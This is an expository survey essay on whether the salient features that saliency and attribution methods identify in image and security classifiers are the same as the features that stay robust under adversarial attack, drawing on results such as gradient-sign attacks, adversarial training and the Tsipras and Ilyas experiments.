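# Can the salient features and the robust features of a neural network be the same?

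## What salient features and robust features are

A neural network that classifies images takes in one number for each pixel and returns a score for each possible label. Researchers who work on explanation ask which parts of an image led to the label. They often answer with a saliency map, a picture of the same size in which the brightest pixels are the ones with the most influence on the score. Researchers who work on security ask how little of an image an attacker would have to change to get a different label, and how to build networks that resist such changes. Both groups look for the features that matter, which the first calls salient and the second calls robust. Whether these are the same features depends a good deal on how the two words are defined, and neither has a single agreed definition.

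In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked LeNet, an early network for reading digits, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each image, they picked a wrong label and computed how fast every output score changes with every pixel. They then ranked the pixels by how much a change would raise the wrong label's score while lowering the others, and called the ranking an adversarial saliency map. Changing the top-ranked pixels produced the chosen wrong label 97% of the time and required changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 in a 28-by-28 image. The influential pixels and the vulnerable pixels are the same in this attack because the attackers chose which pixels to change by their influence on the scores.

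Other examples are less clear-cut. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) discusses a handwritten "2". A person would explain the label by pointing to the white strokes, but the prediction also depends on some of the black background, since whitening pixels on the left and in the middle could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) compares attacked pixels with a class activation map, a coarse heat map of the regions that support a label. When the attack had to change pixels in clusters, the clusters covered the most telling part of the object in five of six example images. When it could change pixels one at a time, some of those pixels fell outside the object, because changes there misled the network more. Six images are too few to measure the overlap, but they suggest that it varies with the rules of the attack.

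### Features, attacks and budgets

"Feature" has two meanings in this literature. An input feature is one coordinate of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. A learned feature is a pattern that the network computes from many input features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) treats a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers, for example one that returns how furry the animal in a photograph is. In a deep network, it identifies the learned features with the activations of the second-to-last layer, which the final layer combines in a weighted sum. Saliency maps usually score input features, while much of the theory of robustness concerns learned ones, so comparing salient and robust features requires some way to map learned features to input features.

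An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the network's prediction changes. In the best-known one, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon. They changed each pixel by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change came from a single formula:

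$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the cost that training reduces, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $x$ is the image and $y$ is its correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the cost changes with each pixel. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the cost.

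Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny changes are enough. Suppose the score is $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of pixels. Adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the image raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the total shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects cancel on average.

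The limit $\epsilon$ is the attack budget, and it has no meaning without a norm, that is, a way to measure the size of a change. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, review the usual family of norms. For a change $r$ with entries $r_k$,

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |r_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the $\ell_p$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and with $p=2$ it is straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest change to any single pixel counts. If an attacker changes a hundred pixels by 0.01 each, the total change has size 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 0.1 in $\ell_2$ and 0.01 in $\ell_\infty$, whereas changing one pixel by 1 has size 1 in all three. Papernot and colleagues instead counted the changed pixels.

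The meaning of "the attacked pixels" depends on the norm used to limit the attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Papernot's attack alters a small set of input features, while the gradient-sign attack alters most or all of them. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so an attacker has little reason to leave any pixel alone, and one can only ask which changes did the most damage. If the budget instead limits the number of pixels, the attacker has to choose which ones to change, and one can overlay the chosen set directly on a saliency map.

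There are also two ways to pose the attack. One can look for the smallest change that alters the prediction,

$$\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x),$$

which gives every image its own distance to the nearest mistake. Or one can fix $\epsilon$ and look for the change within that budget that raises the loss (the network's error on that image) the most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their method of adversarial training on the fixed-budget version:

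$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that the attacker may make, for instance every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change with the highest loss $L$ for each training image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters so that this worst loss is small on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient-sign steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best MNIST network kept an accuracy of more than 89%, while accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection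 of small colour photographs, was 46%.

From here on, a "robust network" means one trained this way or by another method with the same aim, and a "standard network" means one trained on ordinary data. Robustness is a matter of degree, as the CIFAR-10 figure indicates, and it holds only for the norm and budget in question.

### What makes a feature salient

The simplest measure of salience is the size of the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear score $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$ for class $c$, where the size of each weight plainly measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

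$$w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\Big|_{I_0}$$

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues shows the largest absolute value of these weights across the colour channels at each pixel. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. They also interpret the weights as derivatives, so that large values mark the pixels where the smallest change has the largest effect on the score. They expected such pixels to lie on the object. An attacker trying to alter the score with small changes to the image would look for the same pixels.

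Gradients describe what happens near the input and can miss how the prediction came about. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy is attribution: choose a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and divide the difference between $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ among the input features. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature $i$ the share

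$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input. In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to exactly $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

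Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the features. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns everything to $x_1$. Another method, from the economics of cost-sharing, assigns half to each, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on the baseline. If it is a black image, then $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, and so is the attribution. The black background of the handwritten "2" would therefore receive no attribution, even if whitening it would greatly help an attacker.

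Salience can also mean how much the output changes when a feature is removed. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tests this by covering parts of an image and observing how the classifier's output changes. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) note that most tests of explanations assume that removing the salient features should change the prediction a lot and removing the rest should change it little. But no pixel value stands for missing information. Removing regions by painting them black makes bright pixels look important and a dark-coloured dog look unimportant. Because the background in MNIST images is already black, Wu and colleagues inverted the brightness of pixels there instead of deleting them.

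Removing a feature also differs from what an attacker does. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), a study of classifiers for network traffic, separates feature importance from feature sensitivity for this reason. Replacing a feature with values that occur in the data is a reasonable way to measure its importance, but an attacker can often choose values that never occur there. A feature with a modest effect on ordinary accuracy may therefore still be an easy target.

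Finally, a set of input features can be salient in that it suffices for the prediction. Wu and colleagues define such a set as one that guarantees the prediction: as long as its features keep their actual values, no change to the others within the attack budget can alter the result. The set must also be minimal, so that the guarantee fails if any member can change too. Unlike the other three measures, this one depends on the attack budget. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that more pixels became irrelevant as they tightened the budget from 100% of the brightness range to 10% and then 5%. At 1%, no change within the budget could alter the prediction, so the sufficient set was empty and no pixel was salient.

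### What makes a feature robust

The most influential definition concerns learned features. Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and rescale every feature $f$ to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each input, where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of such changes:

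$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps the classifier on clean data, but an attacker can change the input so that the feature misleads the classifier.

Suppose a feature takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ and agrees with the label on 90% of images. Its usefulness is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. If an attacker can make it disagree with the label on only another 5% of images, its worst-case usefulness is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can force disagreement on every image, its worst-case usefulness is $-1$, and the feature is useful but non-robust, even though the clean data are the same in both cases.

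These definitions depend on the data and the allowed changes, not on a particular network, so a feature can be robust even if no classifier relies on it. Ilyas and colleagues represent a feature's influence separately, as the weight $w_f$ in a classifier that outputs the sign of $b + \sum_f w_f f(x)$. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of a useful non-robust feature is looser than the idea behind it, since such a feature could in principle be a mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a version for several classes, in which a feature is non-robust when a small attack makes it correlate with a different class.

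For input features the word has a different use, in which a robust feature is one that protects the prediction when it stays fixed. Hsieh and colleagues measure this with the smallest successful attack on a set $S$ of input features:

$$\epsilon^*_{S} = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x), \;\; \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S$$

Hsieh and colleagues apply the measure twice to any set of supposedly relevant pixels. If the explanation is good, an attacker should need a large change to alter the prediction when the relevant pixels are fixed, but only a small one when those are the only pixels the attacker can change. The first test is a graded form of sufficiency, because if the attacker needs a change larger than $\epsilon$, the fixed pixels guarantee the prediction against any change to the others of size up to $\epsilon$. In practice, Hsieh and colleagues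 estimate the required change by running an attack, so their estimates don't provide this guarantee, since a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller change.

Other researchers call an input feature robust when changing it has little effect. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a system for selecting features, attacks each input and computes integrated gradients along the path from the clean version to the attacked one. It averages the result over many inputs, normalises it and subtracts it from 1, so a feature scores high if changing it contributed little to the attack. Wang and colleagues tested the underlying attributions on adversarial MNIST images. Undoing the attack at the 40 pixels with the largest attributions made about 90% of the images harmless, against about 50% for 40 random pixels and none for the pixels with the smallest attributions. The score evidently identifies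 the features responsible for the damage. It is a poor guide to which features are worth keeping, since a pixel with no effect on the prediction would count as perfectly robust. Wang and colleagues average it with measures of predictive power before they use it.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) has a stricter variant for decision trees, which formally guarantees that the output stays the same when only one feature changes within a given range. The usual importance scores for trees generally give some weight to more pixels than this test identifies as sensitive.

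The two uses of "robust" for input features conflict. In the linear model, where each pixel can move by up to $\epsilon$, changing pixel $i$ shifts the score by up to $\epsilon|w_i|$, and holding it fixed reduces the attacker's maximum shift by exactly that amount. The pixel with the largest $|w_i|$ therefore protects the prediction most when fixed and endangers it most when free. Hsieh and colleagues would rank this pixel first for robustness, while Wang and colleagues would rank it last.

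### Which definitions fit together

Crossing the meanings of salience with those of robustness gives twelve pairs, and the definitions alone decide about half of them.

| A feature is salient by… | Learned feature that still predicts the label under attack | Input feature that protects the prediction when fixed | Input feature whose perturbation changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Question for evidence | Hold together in a linear model; otherwise a question for evidence | Exclude each other |
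| Attribution | Question for evidence | Question for evidence | Can hold together, unless the attribution is of the attack itself |
| Effect of removal | Question for evidence | Question for evidence | Can hold together |
| Sufficiency | Question for evidence | Hold together by definition | Can hold together |

If a feature has a large gradient, then almost by definition the score responds strongly to small changes in it, though the label may stay the same. A feature can be both salient and robust if salience is measured by attribution or removal. In the one-variable example of Sundararajan and colleagues, the input $x=2$ receives the full attribution of 1, and setting it to zero reduces the output to zero, yet any change smaller than 1 has no effect. The same is possible if salience means sufficiency. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if either of two pixels is on, and both are on in a given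 image. Keeping the first pixel on guarantees the output, so that pixel is a sufficient set by itself, but switching it off alone doesn't change the output.

For learned features, the definitions don't determine whether the salient and robust ones are the same, because a correlation across a whole dataset doesn't determine which pixels matter in one image. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) places the robust features inside a larger set of features that are "salient or robust", but this would be true of any two properties, so it doesn't show how much the two overlap. The paper also uses "salient" to mean belonging to the object rather than the background, which the handwritten "2" shows is different from influencing the network.

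Researchers have taken three positions on how salient features and robust features relate. The first is that they differ, because the more a feature influences the network's output, the more exposed it is to attack. *CAMERAS* (2021) holds that attacks and saliency maps pursue the same objective, and *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) reports that vulnerability is concentrated in the features with the most leverage. The second position is that the two sets converge as networks become more robust. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that the saliency maps of more robust networks follow the content of the image more closely, although *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cautions that in some other kinds of data, robust features do not match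 patterns people can recognise. The third position comes from logic and treats explanations and attacks as distinct sets of input features that determine each other. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes this relation as a generalised form of hitting-set duality, in which every set of one kind shares at least one member with every set of the other.

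## The case that influential features are the vulnerable ones

The simplest saliency map and the simplest attack start from almost the same calculation. The map ranks pixels by the gradient of the network's score, while Goodfellow and colleagues' gradient-sign attack uses the gradient of the loss. With only two labels, the loss usually depends on the image through a single score, so both gradients rank the pixels in the same order. With more labels, the orders can differ because the loss also depends on the scores of the wrong labels. The case for separating salient from robust features builds on the close relation that remains between the two rankings.

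### The gradient and the strongest small attack

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how much damage a small attack can do. Near an image $x$, the change in loss is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its change. The largest change in loss that an attacker can cause within the budget $\epsilon$ is therefore

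$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big| \;\approx\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The norm on the right generally differs from the norm of the budget. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $q=1$, and the damage is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients of all the pixels. With an $\ell_2$ budget, $q=2$, and the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. With an $\ell_1$ budget, $q=\infty$, and the best attack changes only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient. The gradient determines the best small attack in each case, but only the $\ell_1$ attack is confined to the most salient pixel.

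*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found a related pattern in image networks by measuring how much each region of the image contributed to an attack. These contributions resembled the sizes of the changes in each region under an $\ell_2$ attack, but not under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The $\ell_\infty$ result would be expected if the attacker changes most pixels by similar amounts and the gradient determines which changes matter.

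The formula is exact only for infinitely small changes, and researchers disagree somewhat about how well it holds for attacks of realistic size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a one-to-one relation between a network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability, and concluded that first-order effects dominate in practice. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are markedly non-linear even within a small perturbation, and more so in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. It argued that this refutes the assumption behind Goodfellow's linear explanation. Both findings could be right, since a function can bend many times along a path and still rise about as far as its initial slope predicts. However, the relation Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found concerns total damage, and a gradient that predicts the total well may still be wrong about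 how much each pixel contributed.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct Goodfellow's argument that the shift in a linear score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, which holds only if the average weight stays the same. In practice, engineers start training with smaller weights when a network has more inputs. With $d$ pixels, the typical size of a single pixel's gradient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sum of these sizes over all pixels grows like $\sqrt{d}$. They proved this growth for a wide class of untrained networks and found in experiments that it persists after training, though strong regularisation (a penalty on large gradients) weakens it. As images get larger, each pixel therefore tends to have less influence while the network becomes more vulnerable.

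An attack that adds up many small effects should succeed less often when it can change fewer pixels. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025), when a mask limited the attacks to a quarter of the image, the success rate of the gradient-sign attack fell from 76% to 22%, and that of projected gradient descent fell from 100% to 36%. A third attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small successful change, still succeeded between 72% and 88% of the time at every mask size. Its perturbations had sharper peaks with smaller masks, so it probably compensated for having fewer pixels by changing them more.

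Attackers can also use saliency scores to choose which features to change. Papernot and colleagues did this with gradients, and *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) proposes using SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

A small linear example shows why "the most influential feature" is ambiguous. Suppose that a classifier adds up 101 weighted input features and answers "yes" if the total is positive. One strong feature has weight 1 and value 1. A hundred weak features each have weight 0.1 and value 0.2. The score is

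$$1\times 1 + 100\times 0.1\times 0.2 = 1 + 2 = 3$$

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon=0.3$ lowers every feature by 0.3, with these results:

| | Weight | Contribution before attack | Loss to the attack | Contribution after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| One weak feature | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| All hundred weak features | 10 in total | 2 | 3 | −1 |
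| Whole score | 11 in total | 3 | 3.3 | −0.3 |

The attack flips the prediction to "no". When features are ranked individually, the strong one is by far the most salient, with ten times the gradient of any weak feature and fifty times the attribution, measured from a baseline of zero. It is also robust, keeping 70% of its contribution under attack. As a group, however, the weak features are more salient than the strong one because they supply two thirds of the original score, and they are also vulnerable, accounting for about 91% of the damage.

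A saliency map scores each pixel separately, so a map of this classifier would show one bright pixel and a hundred faint ones. Someone using the map to choose one pixel to protect would pick the bright one, which would prevent only 0.3 of the 3.3 points of damage. Even with that pixel protected, the score would fall to zero. The map ranks individual pixels correctly, since no other single pixel would help an attacker more, but it gives little idea of the faint pixels' combined effect.

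For the same classifier and input, the strong feature's share of the drop in the score depends on the norm. The smallest $\ell_2$ attack that brings the score down to zero has size $3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.12, and lowers the strong feature by 1.5 and each weak one by 0.15. The smallest $\ell_1$ attack has size 3 and changes only the strong feature. The strong feature's share rises from 9% under $\ell_\infty$ to 50% under $\ell_2$ and 100% under $\ell_1$.

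Real data can behave like the $\ell_\infty$ case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of pixels through a curve to get a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The gradient-sign attack is the strongest possible attack on such a model within its budget. The error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% when the attack could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. The attack pattern, which is the sign of each weight, looked unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7 to a human observer.

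### Why an accurate classifier relies on weak features

In the worked example, someone simply chose the weights. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed that the search for accuracy can produce the same kind of classifier. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input features are

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

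The strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$, for example 95%. Each of the $d$ weak features is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label, where $\eta$ is very small. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of many predicts it very well because the random parts cancel.

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the average of the weak features lies around $0.03$ or $-0.03$ with a spread of only 0.01. Its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature $x_1$. Suppose an attacker can move every input feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. This is far too little to change the sign of $x_1$, but it is enough to move the average of the weak features across zero. A classifier that relies on this average then answers correctly less than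 1% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier can escape the problem. If a classifier has an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on clean data, its accuracy against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\epsilon\ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, the limit on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. The limit falls to zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

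The proof uses an attacker who leaves $x_1$ alone and subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. Afterwards, the weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks the same as a clean input of the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that answers correctly in one of these cases must answer wrongly in the other. Let $a$ be its error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is right, and $b$ its error rate on clean inputs where $x_1$ is wrong. The error on clean data is $pa+(1-p)b$, which is at most $\delta$ by assumption. Under the attack, those two error rates become rates of success and swap their frequencies:

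$$\text{robust accuracy} = pb + (1-p)a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pa+(1-p)b\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The first inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half. The argument applies to any type of classifier and any amount of training data, so more data would not help.

A second theorem from Tsipras and colleagues describes the result of training a support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier, when $p\le 0.975$ and $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$. Ordinary training yields more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training sets the weights of all the weak features to zero, and both accuracies then equal $p$. The proof allows the strong feature to have the largest single weight in the ordinary classifier, but the weak features still determine the predicted label on at least 99% of clean inputs, whatever value the strong feature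 takes. Ranking features by gradient could therefore put first a feature that almost never affects the predicted label.

The theorem applies to one invented distribution, and how well it describes photographs has to be tested. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of Tsipras and colleagues was 92.20% accurate on clean images and 0.00% accurate against an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 of the brightness range. Adversarial training changed these figures to 79.57% and 41.93%. These results fit the theorem, but an adversarially trained network could lose clean accuracy for other reasons, and with few training examples adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still finds an accurate, fragile one. Networks may therefore depend on fragile features even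 when they could be accurate without them.

### Training on robust features and on fragile ones

Strong and weak features aren't already separated in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to build new training sets that separated them. They then checked what a new network could learn from each set.

Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until its learned features, as an adversarially trained network computed them, nearly matched those of the original. The new image received the original's label. Since the starting image had no connection with that label, any feature that the robust network ignored should have become useless for prediction. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks.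 As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. They tested every network on the original test images, both clean and under $\ell_2$ attacks of two sizes:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
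| Rebuilt from robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network, trained on the robust set, became much more robust although nobody attacked it during training. The control nearly rules out the rebuilding process as the cause, because training on images rebuilt from a standard network gave no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps on the new network, and its accuracy levelled off. It was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images, since the new network kept 62.49% accuracy at $\epsilon=0.25$ on rebuilt test images, against about 48% on the original ones.

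The second experiment removed the useful robust features instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class, made a small $\ell_2$ change that led a standard network to predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog could look just like the original and be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set appears mislabelled, and the only connection between the images and their new labels is the small changes. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

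In one version the target class was random, so the visible content of an image gave almost no information about its label. Training on these images gave an accuracy on ordinary test images of 63.3% for CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, a collection of animal photographs in nine broad classes. Training on the original, correctly labelled images gave 95.3% and 96.6% respectively.

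The other version is a harder test. Each original class had a fixed target, so every dog might be relabeled "cat", for instance. The visible content now predicted the training labels perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would get the ordinary test images wrong. Accuracy on those images was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for Restricted ImageNet, so the new networks must have learned a good deal from the small changes. Researchers disagree about how much of this accuracy comes from features in the data and how much from the network that produced the changes.

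Ilyas and colleagues also connected these features with attacks on other networks. They trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that reached higher test accuracy were also fooled more often, when given standard training on ordinary data instead, by adversarial examples made for the original network. One would expect this if attacks exploit features that networks share and use for their predictions.

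The experiments support the case by showing that fragile learned features can be useful enough for a standard network to depend on. But they don't include a saliency map or measure which features most influenced any one prediction. A standard network might use both robust and fragile features, with the robust ones contributing more on some images.

Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if a network relies on features people cannot recognise, a faithful explanation has to include them, and people will find that part meaningless. An explanation that leaves them out may look sensible but will be incomplete. Some visualisation methods favour smooth or natural-looking pictures, and on this view the pictures improve partly because the methods hide predictive features. As long as a network relies on useful non-robust features, better explanation methods alone cannot make its explanations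 both faithful and meaningful to people. One would have to train the network differently.

The argument also assumes that non-robust features are meaningless to people. This doesn't follow from the definition in the previous section, which mentions only labels and attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable ones, such as a cat's whiskers. Redgrave and Czajka, in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, build a training method on a similar idea. They run adversarial training but forbid changes to the regions that a person or another network has marked as salient, so the network can still learn fragile but predictive features there. If fragile features can be meaningful, a faithful explanation might be less baffling than Ilyas and colleagues expect.

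### Evidence from security software

Pixels have no individual meaning, so it is hard to tell whether the vulnerable ones are the influential ones. Security classifiers, by contrast, use a few dozen named measurements. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (February 2026), Rajhans and Khawarey trained small networks with two hidden layers to recognise phishing websites from 30 features and malicious network traffic from 42. They rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and attacked the networks under $\ell_\infty$ budgets of up to 0.3. The gradient-sign attack at the full budget reduced accuracy on the phishing data from about 91% to 30%.

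Rajhans and Khawarey then ranked the phishing features twice, once by the average absolute gradient of the loss and once by how far each feature's SHAP attribution moved under attack. They report that the same features come near the top of both rankings, and conclude that vulnerability is "concentrated in high-leverage features". They also suggest that the phishing classifier lost accuracy faster than the traffic classifier because it depends more heavily on a few features.

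This evidence is weak for several reasons. Rajhans and Khawarey list insecure forms and the number of dashes in the address among the most sensitive features, but the features they list for unstable attributions concern redirects and external resources. They give no figure for the overlap between the rankings, and they show the feature analysis only for phishing. The gradient ranking is also close to circular as a test of vulnerability, since the attack uses the same gradient. A more direct test, which they didn't run, would compare the damage from an attack on only the top few features with the damage from an attack on the others. An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes every feature with a non-zero gradient, so the fall in accuracy could come from many weak features, as in the worked example.

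The robustness measurements have problems too. Projected gradient descent did less damage than the single-step attack, leaving phishing accuracy near 72%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that when a multi-step attack does worse than a single-step one, the multi-step attack is often faulty. The cause here may be that the attack took only ten steps of 0.01, so starting from the clean input it could move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarey instead attribute the result to the step that pulls inputs back within the budget, but that step would have no effect at the larger budgets. They also summarise robustness by averaging accuracy over all the budgets, and for one adversarially trained network this average is 0.92, although its clean accuracy is 0.73. The attacks would have had to make the network more accurate, which suggests an error.

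Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in another study of network traffic, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*. They ranked 39 traffic features by SHAP attribution before and after three kinds of attack. The top feature on clean data, "Number", remained first under all three, and they describe it as robust. A feature that records the time between packets rose from 33rd to 2nd under the gradient-sign attack and to 4th under projected gradient descent, so anyone relying on the clean-data ranking would have dismissed it.

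This result also needs caution. Sharma and colleagues measured whether a feature's attribution stays stable, not whether changing the feature alters the prediction. An attacker could cause most of the misclassifications by changing "Number" while it remained the top-ranked feature. Two of the three attacks also have identical attributions for every feature, which is very unlikely for attacks that choose their changes differently. Neither study settles whether the most influential features in such classifiers are the ones that attackers exploit.

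### Sensitive features that survive an attack

The argument from sensitivity leaves out how much signal a feature had to begin with. In a linear classifier, a feature with weight $w_i$ and value $x_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can take away at most $\epsilon|w_i|$. If the feature supports the prediction, what remains is

$$|w_i|\,\big(|x_i|-\epsilon\big)$$

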